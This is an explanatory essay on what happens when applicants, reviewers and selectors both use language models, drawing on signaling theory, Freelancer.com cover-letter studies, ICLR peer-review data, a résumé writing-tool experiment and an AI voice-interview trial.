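# When both sides use language models: hiring, peer review, procurement and admissions

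## How writing serves as evidence, and what changes when models write and read it

Many institutions choose among people or proposals partly by reading. Employers ask applicants for cover letters, journals and scientific conferences ask reviewers to judge papers, governments and companies invite suppliers to submit written bids, and universities ask prospective students for essays. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the writers of these texts have been able to draft or polish them with large language models (LLMs), programs that produce fluent prose on request. Some of the people who judge the texts now use LLMs to sort, score or comment on them. Two-sided use means that both the writer of a text and the person or body judging it rely on an LLM.

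Selectors mostly want these texts as evidence of something else, and evidence can lose its value when anyone can produce it with little effort. Economists studied how this happens, and when it doesn't, long before there were language models.

### Why selectors ask for text

An employer cannot know before hiring how good a worker will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes hiring as an investment under uncertainty, like buying a lottery ticket, because the job may take time to learn and the contract may run for a fixed period. The employer can see other facts about the applicant. Spence used "indices" for those outside the applicant's control, such as age, and "signals" for those the applicant can change by spending money, time or effort. His main example of a signal was education, but he thought the same reasoning would apply to promotions, loans and admissions procedures.

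Applicants have every reason to describe themselves well, and anybody can write "I am diligent." Economists call such a message cheap talk. It costs nothing to send, so it proves nothing by itself. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, an applicant who could not bear night shifts gains little by hiding it. A costly signal is an action that shows quality because it costs stronger candidates less than weaker ones. Spence treated this link between cost and ability as a prerequisite. Without it, everyone would invest in the signal in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from it. He counted time and mental strain as costs, as well as money.

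An application letter can serve as evidence because it is easier to write well for someone who suits the job. Someone who knows the work can explain in an hour why they suit a particular job, while someone who doesn't may spend an evening on the same letter and still get it wrong. The relevant quality is tailoring, meaning how closely an application is written for one job or call. Galdin and Silbert (2025) argue in *Making Talk Cheap* that a well-suited worker credibly shows her value by sending a customized letter instead of a generic one, and they count college essays among the texts that have traditionally worked this way.

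### A worked example

Suppose writing a tailored letter takes a strong worker 1 unit of time and trouble and a weak worker 3, and that passing for strong is worth 2 units to either. The strong worker gains 1 by writing, while the weak worker would lose 1 and so doesn't write. An employer who believes that tailored letters come from strong workers will then make hires that confirm the belief. Spence defined an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that the resulting hires do not contradict. This one is called separating because strong and weak workers act differently, so the employer can tell them apart.

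Now suppose a language model cuts the costs of writing a letter to 0.1 for the strong worker and 0.3 for the weak one. If employers still take a letter as a sign of strength, the strong worker gains 1.9 by writing and the weak one 1.7, so both write. This is called pooling, because both kinds of worker act alike and employers can no longer tell them apart by their actions. After some disappointing hires, the employer realizes this and goes back to judging applicants by the average of the pool. If half the applicants are strong, a letter now earns its writer 1 instead of 2. Both kinds may well still write, because employers would take a missing letter as a sign of weakness.

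The weak worker's cost is still three times the strong worker's, but separation failed because the weak worker's cost fell below the value of the prize.

This suggests asking applicants for more work as a remedy. In Spence's numerical example, one group has a productivity of 1 and the other of 2, and a given amount of education costs the first group twice what it costs the second. The employer can tell the groups apart only by setting the educational bar within a certain range. If the bar is too low, everybody clears it. Similarly, at the new costs, a demand for work equal to seven letters would cost a weak applicant 2.1 and a strong one 0.7, and only the strong would comply.

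*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyzes this response in a model where AI providers choose their tools and prices. When imitation gets easier, strong candidates can still set themselves apart, but they may have to produce more to do so, and the extra work can outweigh what the tool saves. This happens because assistance in Vaccari's model saves weaker candidates more effort than stronger ones. In the letter example, if the weak worker's cost fell to 0.2 instead of 0.3, keeping weak workers out would take more than ten letters' worth of work. That would cost a strong worker more than 1, the cost of a single letter before language models existed. The employer would learn as much as before, but the strong worker would be worse off. Vaccari also finds intermediate outcomes, where only some weak candidates imitate strong ones.

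Employers can presumably ask only so much of a cover letter, and asking for more helps only if strong candidates can still write a good one more easily than weak candidates. Models may also remove that advantage in a different way. Spence noted that the difficulty of producing a signal can depend on one kind of ability and not another. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, use the term "manipulation ability" for skill at producing impressive material with little effort. They assume that this skill is unrelated to skill at the job among applicants with similar credentials. For example, among surgeons with comparable records, those who are better at polishing a résumé with AI need not be better at surgery. If letters come to vary mostly with manipulation ability, employers who rely on them will select for skill at producing letters. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that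 AI helps weaker applicants most, which suggests a more complicated relation between the two skills but doesn't directly test their assumption.

### What the text stands for in each setting

Spence's argument applies more strongly to some texts than to others. A scientific paper is the product, so if a model helps an author explain a proof more clearly, readers get a better paper. A reviewer can in principle check the argument on the page, whoever wrote it. A bid describes work that hasn't been done yet, but the winner must sign a contract, so a supplier who exaggerates has to deliver or face the consequences, even if a model wrote the bid. A cover letter or an admissions essay has neither safeguard. It serves only as evidence about a person, and has no further use once that person has the job or the place. Reputation matters too. Spence confined his model to markets with many senders who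 each appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. That describes a school leaver applying to college much better than a construction firm that bids for the same city's contracts every year. Researchers also submit papers year after year, but the large machine-learning conferences hide their names from reviewers.

### Who writes and who reads

The writer model is the language model that produces a text, and the reader model is the one that scores or ranks it. Each side may or may not use one, which gives four combinations, and studies differ a good deal in which combinations they observe.

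Two of the main field studies, one by Galdin and Silbert and the other by Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025), draw on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs. Both compare applicants' letters from before and after models became common, and in both a human employer chooses whom to hire. The platform's algorithm ranks applicants by their past reviews, not their prose. For peer review, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They sorted ICLR's pairs by whether a model had left traces in the paper, the review, both or neither. In a third group of studies, researchers simulate selection by giving texts to a model and having it rate them or choose between them. These experiments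 are the main source of evidence on self-preference, a reader model's tendency to choose text it wrote over text of equal quality from another source.

| | A person reads unaided | A model reads, or helps the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes unaided | Freelancer.com before models spread (Galdin and Silbert; Cui and colleagues); ICLR (Sharma and colleagues) | Human-written texts in simulated selection; ICLR |
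| A model writes, or helps the writer | Freelancer.com after models spread; ICLR | Model-written texts in simulated selection; ICLR |

Most of the evidence that letters have stopped working as signals comes from human readers, and most of the evidence that models favor model text comes from choices that didn't affect anyone's job. The conference data cover real decisions in which both sides used models, but even there, the model's reading usually goes through a human reviewer before it affects the score. It is therefore important to distinguish model-assisted text, which a person wrote with some help from a model, from fully generated text, which a model wrote alone. Sharma and colleagues had to produce fully generated reviews themselves to compare the two.

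### How common the use is

In hiring, the most reliable figures on applicants' use of language models come from platform records and are already old. Freelancer.com launched a tool in April 2023 that writes a tailored letter at one click. Cui and colleagues found that in the following months, 62% of the workers with access tried it at least once, and 17% of all letters were produced with it. Employers could not see which ones. The true share of model-assisted letters must have been higher, since the tool's records would not include letters drafted in ChatGPT and pasted in. A more recent survey by the Austrian job site karriere.at was published through APA-OTS's *Bewerbungsunterlagen* (2026). Half of 1,005 users said in 2026 that they had used AI for application documents, up from 27% in 2024. The company was surveying its own users, and the figures include anyone who has ever used AI this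 way, not just those who do so routinely.

Estimates of how many employers use AI vary widely. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR (60% of the very largest) and 27% used it in recruiting. Vendors report higher figures. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, reported in 2026 that nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026), published in the same trade outlet in July, gives a still higher share and reports that 82% of employers are wary of candidates who use it too.

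Part of the gap probably arises because the surveys asked different questions. SHRM asked what an organization had adopted, so its figure may miss managers who paste résumés into a chatbot on their own initiative. None of these totals measures how often a model judges an applicant's text. The common recruiting uses that SHRM (2026) lists include résumé screening and candidate matching, but also writing job advertisements, which doesn't involve reading applications. In the Resume Genius survey, which has the most informative figures, 19% of hiring managers said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by people, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Letting a model decide more or less alone therefore looks uncommon, even in a vendor's survey.

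Recruiters describe an arms race in which each side adopts models because the other has, and both may end up worse off than if neither had. Kevin Chan, who runs a Singapore HR technology company, told Goh (2026), in *Is AI rejecting my job applications?*, that polished, similarly worded applications push employers to automate more to manage the volume. Volume is also a problem in itself. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) starts from the congestion that results when sending another application takes almost no effort.

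Peer review offers better measurements, because ICLR keeps its papers and reviews public, including rejected papers. Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate how much of each document a model had generated, and counted a document as model-assisted if the fraction exceeded 15%. By this measure, 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were model-assisted. The share of reviews had almost doubled in a year. The 2024 share fits reasonably well with a separate estimate by Latona and colleagues, cited in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted.

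On this evidence, reviewers adopted models faster than authors did, though the figure for papers depends heavily on the threshold. An author who had a model rewrite only the introduction of a long paper could easily stay under 15%. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) uses a looser test, any sign of a model's involvement, and estimates that around 10% of all papers published in 2024 meet it. The vocabulary for the detector that Sharma and colleagues used came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text from others. The detector also measures only wording, so it cannot distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely, reached a verdict and then had a model tidy the prose from one who had a model write the review without opening the paper. Reviewers wrote the ICLR 2025 reviews in late 2024, so even these figures are two years behind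 the models people use now.

Procurement and admissions have no public archive like ICLR's. Suppliers treat bids as confidential, and universities do not publish essays alongside their admissions decisions, so it is much harder to measure reliably how much either side uses language models. Cui and colleagues say, without giving a rate, that college applicants increasingly use them and that admissions offices, like employers, generally cannot detect this.

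### Four views of what follows

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. The first, held by Galdin and Silbert, is that when writing takes little effort it stops being a useful signal, and selectors become worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones. The second is that AI help gives readers better information by removing errors that hide ability. Its supporters can cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which spelling and grammar assistance raised workers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied. The third is that models used as readers favor text written by models, so the choice of writing tool can matter more than the writer's merit. The fourth is that the outcome depends on the selection rule. Qian and Yu propose a rule that admits applicants with strong credentials directly and asks for written material only from some of those it would otherwise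 reject.

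## The view that cheap writing destroys the signal

Popular accounts of this view start from the hours that a good cover letter used to take. Two examples are Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* and the economist Judd Kessler's comments in Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026). Both cite data from Freelancer.com, where researchers could see the letters, how long workers spent on them and whom employers chose.

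Before ChatGPT, the average cover letter in Galdin and Silbert's data was 89 words long, and workers took a median of 42 seconds to read the job advertisement and write the letter. Surprisingly, there is good evidence that employers still learned something from these letters.

### What a tailored letter used to reveal

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 small coding jobs that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each job had a fixed price and a budget of $30 to $250. Workers applied with a short letter and a bid, meaning the price they would charge.

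To score the letters, Galdin and Silbert had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model read each one alongside the job advertisement and answer nine questions with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions dealt with tailoring: whether the worker had read the advertisement, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how hard the task was, and offered a plan or a pertinent question. A general offer to build websites earned nothing for understanding the goal, while an offer to build the payment page for this client's car company earned points. The other four covered qualities that a worker could reuse across applications, such as relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring answers counted double, but dropped to zero if the letter differed by less than 4% from another letter by the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model disagreed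 with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

They used click records to measure effort as the time between a worker first opening the advertisement and submitting the application. This measure is crude, since someone may leave the page open and do something else. They discarded times under 4 seconds or over 12 minutes, and had usable times for 70% of applications.

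Galdin and Silbert then estimated how an employer's choice depended on the letter's score, the bid, and the worker's reputation, country and time of arrival. Before ChatGPT, improving a letter's score by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $148. When they scored letters only on the tailoring questions, the equivalent cut was $26.92, compared with $6.58 for qualities that could be reused in other letters.

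Employers had no use for the letters themselves, so they must have been reading them as evidence. In more than 99.9% of applications, the worker had never worked for that employer. When the same worker spent twice as long on an application, its score rose by about 0.4 points. Among workers who got the job, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing with a five-star rating. With other traits held equal, accounting for the time spent removed about two-fifths of this association. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers valued tailoring largely because it revealed effort, which predicted good work but which employers could not see directly.

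### What changed

The data for the later period came mostly from jobs posted after March 26, 2024, nearly a year after Freelancer.com launched its writing tool. The letters' average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters written with the tool averaged 11.9. Before ChatGPT, letters near the top of the scale had won jobs nearly four times as often as the average application.

By 2024 a better letter helped a worker much less. The value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in letter quality had fallen from $25.67 to $14.85. A 3-point improvement had once raised a worker's chances by 30% to 40%, but now raised them by about 10%. The decline began soon after ChatGPT came out and deepened after the platform introduced its own tool.

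The letters' scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could infer less about the worker from the difference. Among the workers they hired in this period, the letter's score no longer predicted five-star completion. Galdin and Silbert had data on only 1,659 such hires, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

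For letters written with the tool, the relation between effort and score turned negative. When the same worker spent twice as long on a letter, its score fell by about 0.2 points, probably because the unedited draft already contains everything the scoring questions reward and editing tends to remove some of it. Effort still predicted good work almost as well as it had before ChatGPT. Conscientious workers were still on the platform, but employers could no longer identify them from their letters.

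### A market without informative letters

Comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of less informative letters on who lost work, because language models may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well workers did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT, estimated it from the data, and then removed the letters from the model.

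Each worker in the model has a cost *c*, the lowest payment for which they would do the job, and an ability *a*. The worker chooses a bid *b* and an effort *e* to make this as large as possible:

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a))

P is the chance of getting the job. The first part is the worker's expected profit from applying, and the second is the cost of writing, which the worker bears whether or not the application succeeds. Doubling the effort quadruples that cost. One more unit of ability cuts it by about 63%, which meets Spence's requirement that the signal cost less for stronger candidates and leads abler workers to put more effort into their letters. More effort raises the score on average, but luck also affects it. Ability improves the letter only by leading to more effort, so workers who put in the same effort write equally good letters on average, whatever their ability.

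Employers see the score, but not the effort or ability behind it. They estimate ability from the score and the worker's reputation, country and arrival time, and weigh this estimate against the bid. They hire the most attractive applicant, or nobody. In equilibrium their estimates are right on average, because they match the abilities of the workers who actually send such letters.

Researchers cannot see ability either, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it from how hard people worked on their letters. The hiring records show how much extra effort improved a worker's chances. A worker should keep adding effort until the expected earnings from a little more no longer justify the work. Someone who puts in more than others with the same amount at stake must therefore find effort easier, and the model counts that person as more able. This inferred ability also predicted five-star completion, so the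 measure is meaningful. But the method guarantees that the people it counts as able were good at using letters, and so had something to lose. Galdin and Silbert accept that the direction of their main result was predictable, but say its size was not.

They estimate that employers would pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. Reputation, country and arrival time explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The letter's score predicted ability much better, with a correlation of 0.55.

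In the simulation, writing takes no effort, so everybody can send a perfect letter and employers ignore letters. They instead judge each worker by the average ability of workers with the same reputation, country and arrival time. The table compares this market with the one before ChatGPT. A worker's surplus from a hire is pay minus costs, and an employer's is the worker's value minus pay.

| Outcome | Change when letters carry no information |
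|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth by ability | 19% less often |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth by ability | 14% more often |
| Average winning bid | Down 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68 |
| Jobs filled, leaving out those the employer abandoned | Down from 71.1% to 70.0% |
| Workers' surplus | Down 4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | Down 1% |

Employers lose little, because the lower wages roughly make up for the weaker workers. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong worker would do work worth $160 to the employer and accept no less than $90, while two weak workers would each do work worth $100 and accept no less than $60. If the employer can judge ability from the letters, the weak workers bid each other down to $60, which would leave the employer a gain of $40. The strong worker would offer the same gain at $120,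 so she wins the job by asking slightly less and makes about $30. Now suppose the employer can't judge ability from the letters and, as Galdin and Silbert assume, doesn't infer it from the bids either. A weak worker wins with the lowest bid, $60, and the employer still gains $40. The strong worker loses the $30 she would have made, and no one else is better off.

This happens only because the strong worker is more expensive. If she would work for $50, she could underbid the others and get the job without a letter. On Freelancer.com, ability and cost had a weak positive correlation of 0.19, perhaps because better workers have better alternatives. So when employers choose more by price, the work tends to go to less able people. In the simulation, the chances of being hired fell most, by 24%, for workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost. Equally able workers in the bottom fifth for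 cost could still compete on price, and their chances fell by 15%.

The loss of total surplus is small compared with the change in who gets hired, because workers no longer spend time on letters and the less able workers who win the jobs tend to give up less by taking them. On these estimates, easier writing mainly shifts work and income from more able workers to less able ones.

### What happened when the tool arrived

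Cui and colleagues had a comparison group, which Galdin and Silbert's before-and-after figures lack. On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com launched its tool without warning for all members on a Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or a more expensive one, and only for them. Cui and colleagues compared how results changed for workers with and without the tool, using 2.5 million applications from 17,759 workers. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT, only five weeks before the launch. Cui and colleagues allowed for GPT-4 having affected the two groups differently, but had to assume that the difference settled within a month.

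Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the words that a letter shared with the job advertisement, giving rarer words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 3.56 percentage points, about half the earlier rate of 7.02%. They describe the callback result as significant only at the 10% level, although their printed standard error implies that it is just significant at the 5% level. Their estimates for job offers were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Workers were competing for the same jobs, so part of the measured gain may be callbacks that workers without the tool lost.

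The gain in callbacks faded after two months, while the letters stayed as tailored as before. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have learned to recognize letters written with the tool. Employers may instead have stopped rewarding tailoring. In either case, early users benefited only until employers adjusted, as one would expect if the letters were losing their value as evidence.

Access to the tool helped weaker writers more. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average improved their tailoring about half as much as workers one standard deviation below average. This narrowed the gap between the two groups' letters but, as far as anyone knows, did not change their skill at the work itself.

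To measure the effect across the whole market, Cui and colleagues used all 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link with job offers by 79%, even though workers had used the tool for only 17% of letters. In the paper's simple model, this minority has a large effect because employers cannot see who used the tool, so they discount every good letter by the chance that it had help.

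In one of their simulations, half the workers have the tool, which adds 1 point to a letter's quality, and quality otherwise depends equally on productivity and luck. Before the tool, an employer who saw a letter of quality 2 would estimate the worker's productivity at 1 point above average. Afterwards, the employer sees a 68% chance that the tool helped and lowers the estimate to 0.66. For a letter of quality 0, the estimate falls from average to 0.22 below it, so the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 1 to 0.88. In practice the tool helped weak writers more than strong ones, which should shrink the gap further. Productive workers who write their own letters are hurt most, because employers no longer give them full credit.

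Employers gave more weight to past reviews instead. The link between a worker's review ranking and callbacks grew by about 5%, though the link with job offers did not change. That should favor established workers. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, newcomers' chances fell by 7%, while those of workers with the best reputations rose by 2%. Ashlagi and colleagues similarly find, in a theoretical paper that Qian and Yu summarize, that a firm that learns less from applications relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have suited the job.

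Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Like the simulation, this suggests that employers kept filling jobs at about the same rate, even if they were choosing different people.

### How far the evidence goes

"Destroys" is too strong a word for what happened on Freelancer.com up to 2024. About half of the link between tailoring and callbacks survived in the data Kessler was citing when he said in Fortune that employers there stopped relying on cover letters. Galdin and Silbert's $14.85 is 58% of the earlier value. The simulation sets the value of letters to zero, so the real changes by mid-2024 were presumably smaller than its 19% and 14%. Writing tools have improved a great deal since then, so letters may well have lost more of their value, but neither study has later data.

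The simulated employers also have few ways to adapt. They cannot talk to applicants before choosing, although real employers on the platform often do, and they cannot hire anyone on trial. Galdin suggests, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers could hire a worker for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. The cost estimates also need some caution, because more than a quarter of workers came out with negative costs, as if they would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to newcomers who accept a bad deal to build a reputation, a motive their model leaves out. Much of the result depends on the correlation between ability and cost, which comes from those same estimates.

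The volume of applications may explain part of the decline. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an employer with 63 letters may read each one less carefully, however informative it is. Galdin and Silbert tried to limit this problem by counting only the applications that an employer probably looked at. Stronger evidence against the volume explanation is that letters also stopped predicting good work, which hurried reading would not obviously cause. Nobody has yet separated the effect of volume from the effect of less informative letters.

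Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade letters, many of which a language model had written. If the grader rated such letters more highly than employers did, the scores would have risen for reasons that didn't matter to employers, and tailoring would seem to have lost more value than it had. Cui and colleagues' study used a word-overlap measure, which avoids this problem and also shows a large decline. But that measure has a different weakness, because a tool that is given the advertisement can easily repeat its words.

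Some evidence suggests that letters written with the tool can still be informative. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of them within a minute. But when the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about half the average chance for such letters. This seems to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's finding that extra time lowered the score. Perhaps editing adds something that employers notice but neither measure captures. Or perhaps workers put more effort into letters for jobs that suit them, and employers choose them for reasons other than the editing. Cui and colleagues do not claim that the editing caused the offers.

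Both studies assume that employers read the letters themselves. Neither could observe whether an employer had pasted the letters into a chatbot, so they cannot show what happens when both sides use models.

Small coding jobs also differ greatly from most hiring. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments on cover letters in settings closer to ordinary recruitment. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) reports that in one of them, some job seekers could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo judged the letters. ChatGPT improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this did not lead to more interview invitations. It had mainly improved the standard passages, while recruiters were looking for personal motivation and clear writing. When recruiters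 knew that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. Abbas Nejad and colleagues still conclude that letters became less informative and that employers and workers may end up less well matched. Their results support the direction of the Freelancer.com findings, but also suggest that the parts of a letter recruiters care about most were harder for ChatGPT to improve, at least with the version these job seekers used.

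The damage could be greater in other settings. Employers on Freelancer.com could consult years of reviews, but Cui and colleagues point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants have no such record.

Galdin and Silbert also limit their argument, expecting models to do harm where people write to persuade, as they do when dozens of applicants compete for each job and each wants to look like the best. Where jobs are easier to find, workers have more reason to explain which kinds of work would suit them, and a model that makes this easier to write could improve the match between workers and jobs.

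## The view that AI help gives readers better information

A résumé full of mistakes may come from a weak worker, or from a good one who writes badly or in a second language. An employer who can't tell which will pass over some good people. Supporters of AI help argue that it lets readers see ability that poor prose hides. They also expect a model used by the employer to gather facts about each candidate that a busy recruiter would miss.

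In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) contrast the "clarity view," in which better writing helps employers see a jobseeker's ability, with the "signaling view," in which good writing is itself evidence of ability. On either view, better writing should help people get hired, so the way to test them is to measure how satisfied employers are with the workers they hire. Satisfaction should fall if writing help conceals weakness and stay the same if it only makes the facts clearer.

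### Writing help for half a million jobseekers

Wiles and her colleagues ran the experiment on a large online labor market in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They gave a random half of 480,948 new members a tool that checked the text of their profiles, which served as résumés. It underlined mistakes and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar, punctuation and word choice, such as "Tiny rooms" for "Rooms that are tiny." The tool could not generate text, so the content had to come from the jobseeker.

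Many people who registered never finished their profiles. The main analysis covers the 194,700 who wrote something and whose profiles the platform approved. These profiles averaged only 70 words. Those written with the tool had 5% fewer errors, and the weakest writers improved most.

In their first month, 3.1% of the members without the tool found work. Access to the tool raised this share by a quarter of a percentage point, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). Among members who found hourly work, those with the tool earned 10% more per hour, at $19.01 compared with $17.25. Members with the tool had not applied for more jobs or asked for more money on average, and workers on the platform rarely bargain. Wiles and colleagues therefore think employers chose different, more expensive workers.

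The effect on hiring is surprisingly large for such a small change in the text. In earlier data from the same platform, one extra error was associated with a 1.4% lower chance of finding work, and a 5% reduction in errors in a 70-word profile probably amounts to less than one error. The tool may also have made profiles easier to read in ways that an error count doesn't measure, or the true effect may lie toward the lower end of the interval.

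### Whether employers were disappointed

When a job ended, employers could give the worker a private rating out of ten. Workers without the tool averaged 8.63 and workers with it 8.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers' written reviews were about equally positive for both groups, and about 8% of workers in each group got a second job from the same employer. Employers paid more for the workers who had used the tool, so any disappointment should have been easier to detect.

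This evidence is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 4,250 workers had private ratings and most of them would have found work anyway. For every 108 people who found work with the tool, about 100 would have done so without it. If those 100 averaged the usual 8.63, the other eight must have averaged about 7.6 to bring the overall average down to 8.56. That is a full point lower, but with so few ratings the difference could easily be due to chance.

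Wiles and colleagues estimate a probability of less than 10% that the extra hires were worse by a standard deviation, or 2.4 points. They also calculate that they could have detected a fall of 0.48 points in the overall average, but the eight extra hires would have needed ratings of around 2 out of 10 to cause such a fall. The experiment makes a very large drop in quality unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

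It also can't show what would happen if everybody had the tool, since some of the extra hires may have come at the expense of other workers. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge this, but would partly welcome such a shift if newcomers were taking jobs from established workers. According to the published paper, Wiles and Horton received funding from the platform, and none of the three received any from the tool's maker.

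People writing in a second language would be expected to benefit most, but the experiment gives only modest support for this. The tool improved writing more for people outside the main English-speaking countries, but their chances of finding work rose by 8.4%, compared with 7.4% for the rest, and that difference could be due to chance. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) offers more direct support. It found that ChatGPT made screening less accurate overall but more accurate for people from non-English-speaking countries.

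### Why weak candidates gained nothing in the model

Wiles and colleagues explain their result with a model in which only strong workers have something impressive to reveal. Strong workers have productivity θ_H and weak ones θ_L. A strong worker who takes the trouble to write a good résumé proves her strength and earns θ_H. Everyone else earns *w*, the average productivity of the people without good résumés:

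w = θ_L + (θ_H − θ_L) × p

Here *p* is the share of strong workers among them. A strong worker writes a good résumé if θ_H − w is greater than *c*, her cost of writing. Unlike in Spence's model, this cost is unrelated to ability, so some strong workers find writing hard.

Suppose half the workers are strong, with a productivity of 2, and half are weak, with a productivity of 1. If writing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, about 18% of the strong workers write good résumés, and everyone else earns 1.45. If a tool then halves all the costs, the share of strong workers with good résumés rises to 42%, and everyone else's pay falls to 1.37 because fewer of them are strong. Employers know more than before, and they are no more likely to be disappointed, because they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Weak workers earn less, but only because employers can now identify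 them more easily.

All this assumes that a weak worker can't produce a good résumé, whatever they do. That is reasonable for a tool that corrects spelling, because the résumé of someone with no relevant experience will still show none. But a generative model can propose a convincing plan for the job on that person's behalf, as the letter-writing tool on Freelancer.com did for anyone who clicked. The view therefore holds only if the help doesn't make weak candidates look strong too.

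In the first version of the paper, van Inwegen (who later published as Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton (2023) already wrote that AI writing assistance would likely "ruin" writing as a signal. They expected tools far more capable than the one they had tested. The later working paper leaves open whether writing quality is a useful signal in jobs that involve writing, because too few of the people hired were writers.

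A second experiment suggests that generated text can be less informative even when the writer has little reason to exaggerate. *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching* (Wiles, 2024) describes a trial in which a language model wrote first drafts of employers' job advertisements. Employers spent 40% less time writing and were 20% more likely to post a job, but those jobs were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. Wiles attributes this partly to employers posting jobs they cared less about filling, and partly to the drafts replacing details about the skills employers needed. Employers want suitable people to recognize the job, so this result complicates Galdin and Silbert's expectation that models do harm mainly where people write to persuade.

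### An interviewer that asks everyone the same questions

Supporters of using models on the reader's side argue that models are more consistent than people and can handle more work. Recruiters get tired, skip questions and can talk to only so many people, but an employer can use a model to ask every candidate the same questions at any hour. The largest field test of this idea used spoken interviews.

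*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose. The agent used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience, career goals and willingness to work shifts. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

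After the interview, applicants took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. The AI only collected information, and a human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
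| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are relative increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. Most of the company's recruiters had expected AI-led interviews to be worse, and only 15% had predicted a higher offer rate. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average.

The gain in retention came from more offers, and from more of the people who accepted an offer starting the job (73% compared with 69%). People hired through AI interviews were no more likely to stay once they had started, since 82% of those who started in each group were still there a month later. The company hired more people without any visible loss of quality, which is valuable in an industry with very high turnover. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

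Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviews led to more offers because they gave recruiters better information. Jabarian calls this "improved signal extraction" in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI and asked it fewer questions, and both patterns were associated with job offers in the human interviews.

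Some of the findings fit this explanation less well. Recruiters scored AI-led interviews higher but relied less on the interview and more on the language test. One might expect the opposite if the AI interviews were more informative. Human interviewers also ended many more conversations early because an applicant failed a requirement such as living close enough to the workplace, so some of the extra offers may have gone to people whom a human would have turned away before the test. And recruiters judged their own interviews in one group but recordings of someone else's in the other, which could affect their scores whether or not the interviewer was an AI.

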